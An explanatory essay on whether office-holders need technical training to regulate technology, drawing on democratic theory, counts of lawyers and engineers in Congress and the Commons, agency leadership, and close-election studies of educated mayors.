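# Do Legislators and Executives Need Technical Training to Govern Technology?

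## The question and the terms of the debate

Governments regulate computing through the same institutions that regulate everything else. Legislatures pass statutes on privacy, encryption and artificial intelligence (AI), ministries and agencies carry them out, and courts settle disputes over what they mean. Most of the people in these institutions studied law, business or politics, and relatively few studied engineering or a science. Critics have long argued that this lack of technical training leads to bad rules. Others answer that governing is a different job from engineering, and that legislators don't need a computer science degree to regulate software, just as they don't need a medical degree to regulate hospitals.

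Several terms in this debate have more than one meaning. Technical training means a degree or career in engineering, computing, mathematics or natural science, though some studies add medicine. An office-holder is anyone, elected or appointed, with formal power to make or carry out policy, and an executive is the head of a government, ministry or agency. "Technocrat" is the loosest term, since journalists use it for almost any unelected expert. The political scientist Cheng Li, who studies China's leaders, reserves it for office-holders who have technical training and have worked in a technical profession. Technocratic governance is rule in which technical expertise is a main basis for holding power or deciding policy. In lawyerly governance, legally trained people and legal procedure shape most decisions. The writer Dan Wang has used a similar contrast, between engineers and lawyers, to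 compare China with the United States.

### Four claims

People who complain that politicians do not understand technology may be making any of four claims:

- Office-holders must have technical training themselves.
- Office-holders need enough technical literacy to question their advisers.
- Office-holders need technical staff, meaning trained people who advise them without deciding for them.
- Office-holders should hand technical decisions over to experts.

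The remedies differ a good deal. A strict training requirement would shut most citizens out of office. Officials might need only a course of briefings to become technically literate, and a legislature can fund its own staff. Handing decisions to experts shifts power away from elected officials.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives, has a technical background but still depended on specialists to write technology legislation. In *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, Lieu (2023) described himself as one of just three members of Congress with a computer science degree. The year before, he had introduced a bill on police use of facial recognition. He and his staff had needed more than two years to write it with outside specialists in privacy and technology, and he still had to build a coalition to pass it. Lieu welcomed the arrival of more members who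 knew the technology, but he mainly argued that Congress could not legislate for AI one application at a time. He wanted Congress to move many of the decisions to a new agency with expert staff, much as it had created the Food and Drug Administration to deal with medicines.

### Facts, values and guardians

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing factual questions, such as what will happen if a government adopts a rule, with value questions, such as which outcome is worth having. Engineers have an advantage on many factual questions about computing, but their training gives them none on value questions.

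A 2021 Senate hearing shows how easily technical and policy questions are confused. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked a Facebook executive whether the company would commit to "ending finsta". As GBH (2021), a Boston public broadcaster, reported, a finsta is a second, private Instagram account that a user opens for close friends, so Facebook had no such product to end. The clip became a standard joke about ignorant legislators. Yet according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, his staff had tested Instagram themselves by opening an account in the name of a 13-year-old girl and following accounts on dieting and eating disorders. Within a day, the account received recommendations that in effect promoted self-injury. Techdirt's *The Senate's Finsta Problem* (2021) raised a better objection than the joke, which was that if Blumenthal did understand the word, he was asking Instagram to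 end anonymity, with serious harm to marginalised users. A computing course would have corrected a mistake about vocabulary, but it would not have told him whether teenagers should be able to keep accounts that their parents cannot find.

The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl made this difference central to his argument against rule by experts. He called the opposing view guardianship, after the Guardians who rule in Plato's *Republic*. He gave the subject two chapters in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) and returned to it more briefly in *On Democracy* (1998). He first presented the case for guardianship. Its defenders need not think that their own interests count for more than other people's, only that they know better how to serve everyone's. They can also argue that since people trust surgeons and pilots with their lives, they should be able to trust experts with the state.

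Dahl first answered that following a doctor's advice does not give the doctor the power to decide whether the treatment goes ahead. He quoted the old phrase that experts belong "on tap, not on top". State decisions also differ from personal ones because the state enforces them on people who disagree. Almost every policy involves an ethical judgment about ends, and a trade-off where good ends conflict, as when protecting a wilderness puts miners out of work. Evidence is necessary for such judgments but never sufficient. Even people who agree on the end are usually uncertain about the means. Dahl added that knowledge does not keep rulers honest, and that nobody has a good account of who would choose the first guardians or remove the bad ones.

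In *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) had already applied the argument to nuclear weapons, the field he thought best supported guardianship. He pointed out that someone who thinks any use of these weapons would very probably grow into all-out war, and that all-out war is unjustifiable, must oppose a country ever using them first. That conclusion rests on both a factual judgment about escalation, though a shaky one, and a moral judgment about all-out war. Dahl saw no reason to think that the small circle that made American nuclear policy had any special moral ability, and he suspected that their specialism might even dull that ability.

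In *Making truth safe for democracy*, David Estlund split the case for rule by the wise into three steps: political claims can be true or false, a few people know the truth about them much better than the rest, and that knowledge is a strong moral reason for giving those few people power. Dahl mostly attacked the second step, and his remarks on corruption count against the third. Shaveko (2024) replies in *The democracy and substantive justice* that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, and also questions universal suffrage.

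Dahl makes a good argument against giving experts final authority, but it does not count against technical literacy or expert staff. He thought it undeniable that democratic governments need specialists and called reconciling that need with political equality a serious problem, but he set the problem aside.

Relying on expert advisers becomes difficult when they disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert too. A juror who did not see the crime can still check whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight, and Goldman looked for similar checks on intellectual experts. He proposed five: which one better rebuts the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what those who assess experts say about each, what interests and biases each has, and how often each has been right before.

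Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right checks but doubts that a novice can use them well enough. A well-prepared industry advocate may out-argue a real scientist. Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views independently enough, and judging this takes detailed knowledge of the field. On Levy's account, people can use the checks to extend trust from sources that already deserve it to new ones, but not to decide whom to trust in the first place.

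If Levy is right, an untrained office-holder cannot simply hear both sides and pick the better one. That is a good reason for someone close to the decision to have technical knowledge, but a weaker reason for the office-holder to have it. A computer scientist in a legislature also votes on vaccines, pensions and fisheries, and is a novice in each. Levy also discusses this hazard, called "epistemic trespassing", in which experts make confident but unreliable judgments outside their own fields. A standing technical staff that has earned a legislator's trust looks like the more general remedy, because it gives the legislator a sound starting point.

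### How much technical knowledge, and where

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, has argued for bringing technologists into policy but warns that they will find it strange. In *Technologists vs. Policy Makers* (2020), he writes that technologists want solutions while policy makers want consensus. He recalls visiting Ed Markey, then a representative from Massachusetts, in the early 1990s with other cryptographers who opposed a government plan for breakable phone encryption. The visitors had assumed that being right was enough, but Markey agreed with them and still wanted them to reach a compromise with the FBI.

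Schneier lists other differences in how engineers and policymakers work. Engineers release a product, see what breaks and revise it. A US federal law takes months or years to pass, and Congress may then leave it alone for a decade, so an early mistake lasts. Engineers build for the uses they have in mind, whereas policymakers have to ask how people will actually use the product. He also retells a story from Brian Carver, a Google lawyer who taught at Berkeley. Carver would give his class two cases with nearly the same facts and opposite rulings. The law students took this calmly, but the few computer science students were appalled that there was no single correct answer.

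In *We must bridge the gap between technology and policymaking*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2019, Schneier proposed a career path for "public-interest technologists", people who understand both technology and policy. He wrote that too few technologists want such work, and that legislatures, agencies and campaign groups offer too few posts to those who do. He also thought it wrong that nobody treats ignorance of technology as a failing in an elected official. He did not conclude that policymakers were doing their jobs wrong or ask them to become experts, but he thought they should understand the core technologies, accept well-established findings, and keep technologists on their teams.

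Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, grant that most politicians lack deep technical knowledge but argue that their job doesn't require it. In *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*, a 2024 post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they note that staff work out the details of legislation, and many of them are experts. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also employ technologists. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the law doesn't have to move as fast as the technology, because policy deals with the technology's effects on people. The FTC, for example, has used its existing powers to act against AI companies' deceptive claims. They also argue that governments can manage technology policy because they already manage health and nuclear policy.

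Neither position requires politicians to have technical training, and both take health policy as the model. They differ over how much of the system for bringing technical expertise into policy already exists. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that agencies have too few technical experts but think the gap is closing. Schneier, writing four years earlier, stressed that people lived through many health crises before policymakers learned to listen to doctors, and thought policymakers had not yet learned to do the same with technologists. This disagreement is about staffing levels and budgets, and evidence could settle most of it.

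Writers connected with the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, worry about the opposite problem, too much deference to technical experts. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, argued that Washington had filled its AI advisory bodies mostly with technologists and left out economists, lawyers and others who study AI's effects. He cited Lieu's call for an expert agency as a symptom. His best example is a task force on a national AI research resource, a plan to give academic researchers shared computing power and data. Congress had required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report gave detailed plans for running the resource but, by his count, only two paragraphs to the economic problem it was meant to solve, whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI.

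George Mason economist Tyler Cowen made a broader version of the point in *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI*, a 2023 Mercatus Center column. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, had warned of mass unemployment. Cowen answered that knowing how neural networks learn does not make someone an authority on labour markets.

The objection has force, but it mixes two complaints. The "technologists" whom Mittelsteadt describes include Silicon Valley executives as well as academic computer scientists, and an executive who advises on the regulation of his own industry has a conflict of interest whatever he studied. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, also concedes that most government bodies have too little technical capacity, so he objects to giving technical staff the lead, not to having them. Cowen admits that his optimism about AI rests on prior beliefs, and that there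 is no good way to decide who counts as an expert on such beliefs. Goldman's problem of choosing between experts therefore also applies to choosing between fields, which an office-holder has to do first.

### Where policy power sits

How much a person's training matters depends on what their office allows them to do. Policy power is the ability to set the agenda, write a policy, block it, or decide how officials enforce it. One person seldom has all of these powers.

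In the US Congress, committee chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing, staff do most of the drafting, and party leaders control what reaches a vote. A House member who has a computer science degree but doesn't chair a committee has one vote out of 435. In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, ministries draft most of the bills that pass, so ministers and their civil servants matter more than ordinary members do. Lieu's later proposals show that he saw the difference between giving advice and having power. After serving on a House AI task force that produced more than 80 recommendations, Lieu (2025) asked the House to turn it into a select committee, which could put witnesses under oath and hire its own staff.

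An agency works within a statute, filling in the detail through regulations and choosing which violators to pursue. Because agencies decide so much of a law's technical substance this way, their technical staff are often closer to the decisions than any legislator.

Courts decide what a statute means when someone sues. For 40 years, American judges generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice known as Chevron deference. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to reach their own reading. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities". The dissenters answered that judges lack the expertise to interpret the technical details of such laws, according to Government Executive's *Supreme Court ends judicial deference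 to federal agency expertise* (2024). Both sides had a point. The meaning of a statute is a legal question, on which lawyers are the experts, but in a technical statute the answer may depend on how the technology works.

Congress can still grant agencies discretion after the ruling, as ABA Journal's *SCOTUS curbs agency power in ruling that ends Chevron deference* noted, and judges then enforce the limits of that discretion. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Barczewski, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, suggested that legislators might respond with more specific statutes or more explicit grants of authority. Either response would put more of the technical work on the people who draft bills, so the knowledge of congressional staff matters more than it did before 2024.

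### Four questions for each case

Disputes between experts and office-holders come from different countries and decades, and comparing them requires asking the same things of each.

1. Who decided? The answer is whoever held the policy power, often not the person who made the speech.
2. What training did they have? A law degree and a career in software can belong to the same person.
3. What did the experts say, and did they agree? Expert consensus means broad agreement among researchers in the relevant field. A few famous names on an open letter do not amount to one.
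4. What followed? Events after a decision may owe little to it, and there is rarely a second country that chose otherwise and was alike in every other way.

When office-holders overrule an expert consensus on a factual question and the predicted harm follows, the case supports having more technical knowledge in government, though it does not show whether the office-holders or their staff lacked that knowledge. A result that experts dislike is not evidence that better training would have changed anything if the office-holders overruled them on a question of values.

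## Who holds office, in numbers

The US Congress has far more lawyers than engineers. The standard figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025), which profiles the members who took office in January 2025. It lists 140 House members and 47 senators with law degrees, about 35% of the full membership of 541, which includes six non-voting members from Washington, DC and the territories. It also lists 10 engineers, two physicists, two chemists and one geologist. Another five members had been software company executives, a job people reach from sales or finance as well as from programming.

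About seven in ten members had held elected office before they reached Congress, which makes it a more common background than law. Of these, 251 had served in a state or territorial legislature. At least 91 members had worked as congressional staff, and at least 163 had owned, founded or run a business.

Six years earlier, the 116th Congress had more lawyers and about as many engineers, according to a summary of the same profile for that Congress by IEEE-USA, the American arm of a large professional association for engineers.

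| Background | 116th Congress (2019–20) | 119th Congress (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|
| Law degree | 214 | 187 |
| State or territorial legislator | 246 | 251 |
| Congressional staff | 89 | at least 91 |
| Physician | 16 | 20 |
| Engineer | 11 | 10 |
| Physicist | 1 | 2 |
| Chemist | 1 | 2 |

### How the counts are made

The Congressional Research Service bases these tallies mostly on member profiles published by CQ, a company that sells news and data about Congress. The profiles record the occupations that members declare, and the service does not investigate members' careers for the tallies. Manning warned that the list is not exhaustive, that members did not necessarily practise the listed professions just before their election, and that most members give more than one profession. The rows therefore overlap and cannot be added up. Ted Lieu, the congressman with a computer science degree,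 also has a law degree, so he is one of the 187.

The method also misses people with technical training, because a member who studied engineering and then spent 20 years in business may declare only the business. For the 116th Congress, the official count was 11 engineers, but IEEE-USA named 20 members with a background in engineering or an allied field. Kevin Hern of Oklahoma, for instance, trained as an aerospace engineer and then made his career running McDonald's restaurants. Joe Cunningham of South Carolina was an ocean engineer before he became a lawyer.

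IEEE-USA also counted more broadly. Its 20 names include Bill Foster, a physicist; Jacky Rosen, a computer programmer; and Jerry McNerney, a mathematician who had worked as an engineer at a wind power company. Without those three, 17 remain. If the gap between the two methods was the same in 2025, the 10 listed engineers would correspond to 15 to 18 members with engineering training. That is a guess, but even 18 would be only about 3% of Congress.

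Whether 3% is low depends on the comparison. IEEE-USA thought engineers were doing well because they held roughly 4% of the seats in Congress while making up half of one percent of the population, about 1.68 million people. Almost any graduate profession looks over-represented by that measure, though, because 96% of House members have a degree. Lawyers, at around 1.3 million, are an even smaller share of the population than engineers, but they hold more than a third of the seats.

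### The long decline of the lawyer politician

The fall from 214 law degrees to 187 continues a much longer trend, which the legal scholar Nick Robinson traced in *The Decline of the Lawyer Politician* (2017). Almost 80% of members of Congress were lawyers in the mid-nineteenth century, under 60% by the 1960s, and slightly under 40% by 2015. A series that long has to count lawyers by occupation rather than by degree, because many early lawyers, including Abraham Lincoln, never went to law school.

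Robinson attributed much of the decline in lawyers' share of Congress to competition from a specialised political class of aides and people from advocacy groups, who make politics their career from the start. He also pointed to changes in the legal profession. The recent profiles fit this account, since former staff and former state legislators are now so common, but they don't prove it, because many of those people are also lawyers. Lawyers lost about half their share of Congress, but engineers did not replace them, and there was no equivalent in Washington to the rise of engineers to the top of the Chinese leadership.

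Even after the decline, lawyers run and win far more often than their numbers would suggest. Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, attributed this mainly to money in *Why Are There So Many Lawyers in Congress?* (2020). Lawyers know many other lawyers, who give heavily to campaigns, so a lawyer who decides to run can raise a lot of money in the first weeks, when donors and party figures are deciding which candidates are serious. He did not find that voters prefer lawyers.

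If Bonica is right, the shortage of engineers in Congress is weak evidence of what voters want. It may have more to do with who can ask 200 well-paid colleagues for campaign donations. Engineers at large technology firms are also well paid, but campaign giving is less common in their profession, and few of their colleagues have run for office.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

314 Action has tried to close that gap by recruiting and funding candidates with backgrounds in science and medicine, nearly all of them Democrats. Its political fund put more than $22 million into the 2026 elections, the most in its ten years, according to the group's own memo, *Six STEM Candidates on Frontlines of Taking Back The House* (Giagnorio, 2026). Political Wire's *The Blue Tsunami Swept Doctors and Scientists Into Office* (2026) quoted a Wired report that 14 of the fund's 17 House candidates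 won.

That success rate is hard to interpret because Democrats did well nearly everywhere. They took control of both chambers, and *The STEM Swing* (Knurick 2026) put their House gains at 43 seats with some races still uncalled. A fund that backed 17 Democrats at random in winnable districts would probably have done well too, so the result is only weak evidence for Bonica's argument.

Most of the celebrated winners came from medicine, and none of those named here made a career in computing. Annie Andrews, a paediatrician, won a Senate seat in South Carolina, and Abdul El-Sayed, a physician and epidemiologist, won one in Michigan. Knurick's list of candidates who flipped House seats includes an emergency doctor, a nurse and a nurse practitioner. Other winners had trained in science, mathematics or engineering. *Meet the Doctors and Scientists Who Won in the Midterms* (Haupt, 2026) mentions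 a microbiologist from Georgia and a mathematician from Illinois. The mathematician, Daniel Biss, has a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and taught at the University of Chicago before he went into state politics. *수학·의학·생물학·공학⋯과학자들, 美의회 대거 입성* (김, 2026), a Korean summary of New York Times reporting, adds Rebecca Bennett of New Jersey, who has a chemical engineering degree, and John Cowan, a Republican neurosurgeon from Georgia who studied physics as an undergraduate.

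Election coverage also describes politicians' scientific backgrounds generously. Wired introduced Jamie Ager, a new representative from North Carolina, as one of four winners who were each "either a doctor or a scientist", but he runs a family farm. Knurick described Manny Rutinel of Colorado as a microbiologist. He studied microbiology but went on to take a law degree. The official profile could count him as a lawyer, a scientist or both, depending on what he declares.

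No full count of the new Congress exists yet, since it does not sit until January 2027. WNYC's *The Democratic 'STEM' Wave Sends Record Number of Healthcare Professionals and Scientists* promoted an interview about a record number of doctors, nurses and scientists but gave no figure. Ratevosian (2026), in *28 newly elected members of congress you should know in global health*, provisionally counted 110 first-time members, up from 74 after the 2024 election, and CBS News' *Meet the 19 new senators set to be sworn in* counted 19 new senators. Simmons-Duffin (2026), in *It was a big night for doctors to win seats in Congress*, noted that most physicians who served in Congress in the past were Republicans. This time, medical professionals' gains went to Democrats.

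The change will probably have little effect on how computing is governed. A paediatrician's expertise helps with a vaccine bill but gives little advantage on an encryption bill. Ratevosian also cautioned that nobody yet knows which committees any of the new members will join, and committee seats largely determine who shapes policy on a subject.

An earlier wave gives some idea of how long such gains last. Physics World's *US Congress set to welcome eight new members with scientific credentials* (2018) reported that eight candidates with scientific backgrounds had won that November. Five of them had trained as engineers, a much better result for engineering than 2026 seems to be. The official count was 11 engineers in the Congress that followed and 10 three elections later. Two of the engineers IEEE-USA listed, Cunningham and Elaine Luria of Virginia, won Republican-held House seats in 2018,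 and both had lost them by the end of 2022. Members who win competitive districts in a wave election are often the first to lose their seats when their party's support falls.

### State legislatures

American states pass a good deal of technology law, and engineers make up an even smaller share of their legislatures than of Congress. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *2025 by the Numbers* (2025) reported on a Rutgers University database that classifies every state legislator by education and occupation. In March 2025 it listed 231 legislators with backgrounds in science, engineering or health care out of 7,523, or about 3%. Of these, 193 had backgrounds in health care and 72 in science. Only 22 were engineers, about 0.3% of all state legislators, which is a sixth of the engineers' share of Congress. South Dakota, Wyoming, Idaho, Alabama, Arkansas and West Virginia had no identifiable scientist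 or engineer in the legislature.

The Policy Lab reported that the number of legislators who are scientists, engineers or health professionals fell by a quarter, from 309 in September 2024 to 231 six months later. This probably overstates the decline. The total fell by 78, but over the same months health professionals fell by 18, engineers by four and scientists by two, which accounts for at most 24. The categories overlap, since a legislator can be both a scientist and a health professional. In 2025 the three categories add up to 287, which is 56 more than the published total, but in 2024 they add up to 311, almost exactly the published total. The most likely explanation is that the 2024 total counted people with two backgrounds twice. The real decline was probably closer to 8%.

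### The House of Commons

Britain's House of Commons seems to have more members with science degrees than Congress does. For *MPs with both an educational and occupational background in STEM*, Myers and Coffé built a dataset of every member of the 2015–17 Parliament to study which bills they proposed. Of the 541 MPs with a university degree (by coincidence, also the number of members of Congress), 93 had one in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. That is 17% of the graduates and about 14% of the 650-seat House.

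The British figure is not directly comparable with the American ones, because Myers and Coffé counted degrees, whatever the MP did afterwards, whereas the Congressional Research Service counts declared occupations. The difference matters for someone like Margaret Thatcher, who studied chemistry and worked as a research chemist before becoming a barrister. The British count also includes the life sciences. Of the women in the sample, 11% had studied life sciences and 13% had worked in a related job, compared with 3% of the men on both measures. The number of the 93 who knew anything about computing was surely much smaller.

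The two researchers compared the 17% with the 46% of British students who graduated in these subjects in 2019, and called the gap a problem. The gap is real, but this comparison exaggerates it because most MPs in 2015 had gone to university decades earlier. A fair test would compare them with graduates of their own age.

A newer count uses an even looser definition. In a 2021 summary of the same research, the University of Bath, where Coffé teaches, mentioned an analysis that found 103 of the MPs elected in 2019 had scientific "backgrounds or interests". The rise from 93 to 103 is not evidence that the Commons became more technical, because the newer count can include MPs with an interest in science but no training in it, and it covers the whole House, while the earlier one covered only graduates.

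An elected chamber can have few engineers without being dominated by lawyers. Britain lacks America's concentration of lawyers. Myers and Coffé described humanities graduates as the over-represented group, and Coffé spoke of the dominance of the social sciences.

### The heads of the agencies

Unelected officials run the agencies that handle much of the detailed governing of computing in the United States. The FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telephone, broadcast and internet networks, write rules and decide cases. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and contains the government's technical standards institute. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president.

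President Donald Trump filled these four posts in 2025. Brendan Carr at the FCC and Andrew Ferguson at the FTC had both practised law. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had studied economics and run the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, had a politics degree from Princeton and had worked in technology investment, in government and at the AI data company Scale AI, but not as an engineer or a scientist.

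This was normal for the regulators. Every chair of the FTC from 1995 to 2025 was a lawyer, under presidents of both parties, largely because the FTC acts by bringing legal cases and its chair has to judge which of them will stand up in court. The appointment at the science office was unusual, because its previous heads included a physicist, John Holdren, a meteorologist, Kelvin Droegemeier, and an applied physicist, Arati Prabhakar. Before 2025, presidents usually chose lawyers for the posts that make rules and scientists for the post that gives advice.

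Four people are too few to support much generalisation, and the head of an agency is only its most visible member. The Commerce Department's standards institute employs thousands of scientists and engineers, regardless of what the secretary studied.

### Advisers and company executives

Advisory bodies on AI draw far more heavily on technologists and the tech industry than Congress does. Mittelsteadt, who argued that Washington defers too much to technologists, reviewed their membership in 2023. He counted 22 technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, and four members with nontechnical backgrounds. By his account, every member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defence, was a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider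 or an official from a technical agency.

The 22 out of 26 is 85%, compared with about 3% in Congress, but it includes people who ran technology companies, which often isn't technical training. The commission's members included Safra Catz, then head of the software company Oracle, who has a law degree and came from investment banking, and Andy Jassy, then in charge of Amazon's cloud business, who studied government and took an MBA. Another commissioner, Mignon Clyburn, had published a weekly newspaper before she became a utility regulator and then a member of the FCC. None of the three has technical training under a strict definition that requires a degree or working career in the field.

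In *Inventor CEOs* (2020), the finance scholars Emdad Islam and Jason Zein matched the heads of American high-technology firms to patent records and found that about one in four had a patent in their own name. This count leaves out engineers who never patented anything, which is common in software, so one in four is better read as a minimum for the share with technical experience than as an estimate of the share with a technical degree.

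The very largest firms lean further towards engineers. In 2025 the heads of Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Apple all had engineering degrees, while Jassy, who by then ran all of Amazon, did not. Three of the four engineers also had an MBA, as did Jassy. These five companies are only anecdotal evidence, though, compared with a sample of firms.

The claim that elected officials tend to be lawyers and advisers tend to be technical is therefore only partly right. The United States leans that way, but its regulators are more often lawyers than its members of Congress are. Almost two thirds of members of Congress have no law degree, and the share with a law degree is still falling. Members of the British House of Commons do not tend to be lawyers. Advisers are technical if a career in the technology business counts, and rather less so otherwise.

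Elected officials and regulators hold the formal power. Mittelsteadt conceded that the advisory bodies he criticised had little direct authority, though he considered them exceedingly influential. He also thought that outside experts, such as the heads of AI companies, could profoundly affect policy, even if nobody could measure the effect. His main example was from Britain, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who had favoured light regulation of AI, met the heads of the leading AI companies in 2023. Soon afterwards his government changed its message to stress the technology's risks. Mittelsteadt believed that the meeting had prompted the change, though the timing alone cannot show that. Days later the government took up one of the proposals that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus had put to the US Senate that May.

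## Whether technically trained politicians decide differently

Engineers and scientists hold few seats, but that matters for policy only if they would make different decisions from other people. Studies of whether scientists, graduates, health workers and lawyers do so in office have had mixed results. The most dramatic finding is that Brazilian mayors with scientific training prevented many COVID-19 deaths, but the estimated effect is too large to take at face value.

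### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing places run by technically trained politicians with places run by others is a flawed test of whether training changes decisions, because politicians don't end up in office at random. Parties decide whom to nominate, voters choose among the nominees, and both choices depend on what the place is like.

*The Effects of Educated Leaders on Policy and Politics* (Bastos and Sánchez, 2024) studied Brazil's mayoral elections of 2000 and 2004. Towns where at least one candidate had a college degree had about 43,500 residents on average, compared with about 10,500 in towns with no such candidate. Income per head was also roughly a quarter higher in the first group. If these larger, richer towns had better schools, the mayor's education might have had nothing to do with it.

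Selection can also make educated mayors look worse than they are. *The Demographic Impact of Leadership* (Mattioli, Minello and Nannicini, 2025) cites evidence that denser and richer Brazilian municipalities had more pandemic deaths. Since these cities also elect different kinds of mayors, a simple comparison could make graduate mayors appear responsible for deaths caused by crowding.

Researchers can adjust only for recorded differences between towns, such as population and income. A town where people trust experts may be more willing both to elect an engineer and to wear masks, but censuses don't measure that trust.

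### How a close election helps

The usual solution is a method called regression discontinuity. When an engineer beats a non-engineer for mayor by a handful of votes, rain on election day or a late news story could have reversed the result. Towns where the engineer barely won should therefore resemble, on average, towns where the engineer barely lost, even in ways that nobody has measured. If outcomes in the two groups later differ, the likely cause is who became mayor.

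Exact ties are rare, so researchers include elections that were somewhat less close and use them to estimate what happens at a margin of zero. In this invented example, towns that like engineers also have better hospitals. Each extra point of the engineer's margin goes with one fewer death per 100,000, whoever wins. Having an engineer as mayor prevents another five deaths per 100,000.

| Engineer's margin (points) | Winner | Deaths per 100,000 |
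|---|---|---|
| −20 | Rival | 105 |
| −10 | Rival | 95 |
| −2 | Rival | 87 |
| +2 | Engineer | 78 |
| +10 | Engineer | 70 |
| +20 | Engineer | 60 |

The towns with engineers average about 69 deaths per 100,000 people and the others about 96, so in a simple comparison the engineers appear to save 26 or 27 lives per 100,000. Most of that difference comes from the hospitals. Comparing only the two towns with the closest elections gives a difference of nine, which is better but still too high, because those towns differ by four points of margin. A line through the three towns that the rival won reaches 85 deaths at a margin of zero, and a line through the other three reaches 80. The true effect is the difference between them, five deaths per 100,000.

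Towns scatter around the fitted line, so when only a few have vote margins near zero, one or two unusual towns can tilt the line and greatly change the size of the jump. Researchers also have to choose how wide a window of margins to use. A narrow window leaves few towns, and a wide one brings back the lopsided elections that the method is supposed to avoid.

Published results suggest that this is a serious problem. Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021), in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, collected every regression discontinuity finding from the top political science journals between 2009 and 2018. The estimates tended to bunch just above the conventional threshold for statistical significance, as one would expect if researchers and journals favour results that clear it. A noisy estimate usually has to overstate the effect to clear that threshold.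 They concluded that many of the published effects may be exaggerated.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, gave an extreme example in *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that…* (2020), a post on his blog Statistical Modeling. A published article had used close elections to claim that winning one adds five to ten years to a US governor's life. The result was statistically significant and the researchers had called it robust, but Gelman didn't believe it, and the first reason he gave was common sense. Checking whether an effect of the claimed size is possible is also useful for judging the results on Brazilian mayors.

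### Training and everything that comes with it

However many close elections there are, the method measures the overall effect of electing an engineer instead of the other candidate, not the effect of engineering training alone. Engineers may also be older, richer or more conservative than their rivals, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences.

More than 100 published articles use close elections to study politicians' characteristics. The political scientist John Marshall points out a less obvious problem with this method in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?* (2024). Looking only at close races would create differences between the candidates even if education were assigned by lottery. If voters like graduates, a graduate who only just wins must have some other trait that voters dislike. Marshall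 calls these offsetting traits "compensating differentials".

Suppose voters reward an engineering degree with five extra points and experience in local government with another five. An engineer with both will beat a rival with neither by ten points, so that race won't be in the sample of close elections. Those elections will tend to be between an engineer with no experience and an experienced rival with no degree. If each quality saves five lives per 100,000, towns that elect the engineer will have the same death rate as towns that elect the rival. The estimated effect of electing an engineer will then be zero, even though the degree saves lives.

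A study of close elections that finds no effect from technical training is not good evidence that the training is useless. Marshall notes that the bias in this method can go in either direction, but that the method may understate the effect when traits that voters like also help produce good results.

Bertoli and Hazlett (2025), in *Seeing Like a District*, agree that the method can't isolate a single trait, but they disagree with Marshall about how much that matters. They think people usually want to know the effect of electing one type of candidate over another, because voters choose between whole people. They also think that asking about the effect of a single trait often makes little sense. For example, it is unclear what it would mean for a given politician to have been a different sex, and a politician who had never gone to college might not have run for office at all. They reviewed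 28 articles published in three leading journals since 2020 and found that 17 were inconsistent about which of the two effects they were measuring.

Who is right depends on the proposal. A party deciding whether to recruit engineers can use the results from close elections, because it needs to know the combined effect of technical knowledge and the other traits of engineers who run. A government deciding whether to send its legislators on a computing course needs to know the effect of the knowledge alone, which close elections can't isolate. Most of the argument about technical literacy concerns proposals of the second kind.

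### Scientists in the House of Commons

The two British studies compare members of the same Parliament, adjusting for party and other factors, instead of using close elections. This protects less well against selection bias, but the outcomes have the advantage of being votes and bills, which MPs control themselves, whereas a mayor has only partial control over a town's death rate.

*Do we need more scientists in Parliament?* summarises Mark Goodwin's 2015 journal article, which examined 20 votes on the bill that became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008. The Act allowed a wider range of techniques using human eggs, sperm and embryos under licence, and banned or restricted others. Goodwin counted 54 of 649 MPs as having a scientific background, meaning a degree in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine, or a scientific, technical or medical job.

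After accounting for party, he found no relationship between scientific training and how MPs voted. The 54 MPs with scientific training were no more likely than others to resist restrictions on research, to turn up to vote, or to vote against most of their own party. This held even in free votes, when the parties did not tell their MPs how to vote. The psychologist Dan Kahan similarly found that scientific literacy did not bring Americans with different outlooks closer together on climate change.

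This is limited evidence, because a group of 54 is small enough to hide a modest difference. The subject was also partly a question of values, and an embryologist has no special authority on whether it is right to use embryos in research.

MPs with scientific training had examined the proposals at unusual length before the votes, and Goodwin raised the possibility that their committee's recommendations guided other MPs. If so, the scientists could have changed the law a good deal by persuading their colleagues, without voting any differently from them. He suggested that people who want more evidence in policy might do better to work on committees and early scrutiny than on getting more scientists elected.

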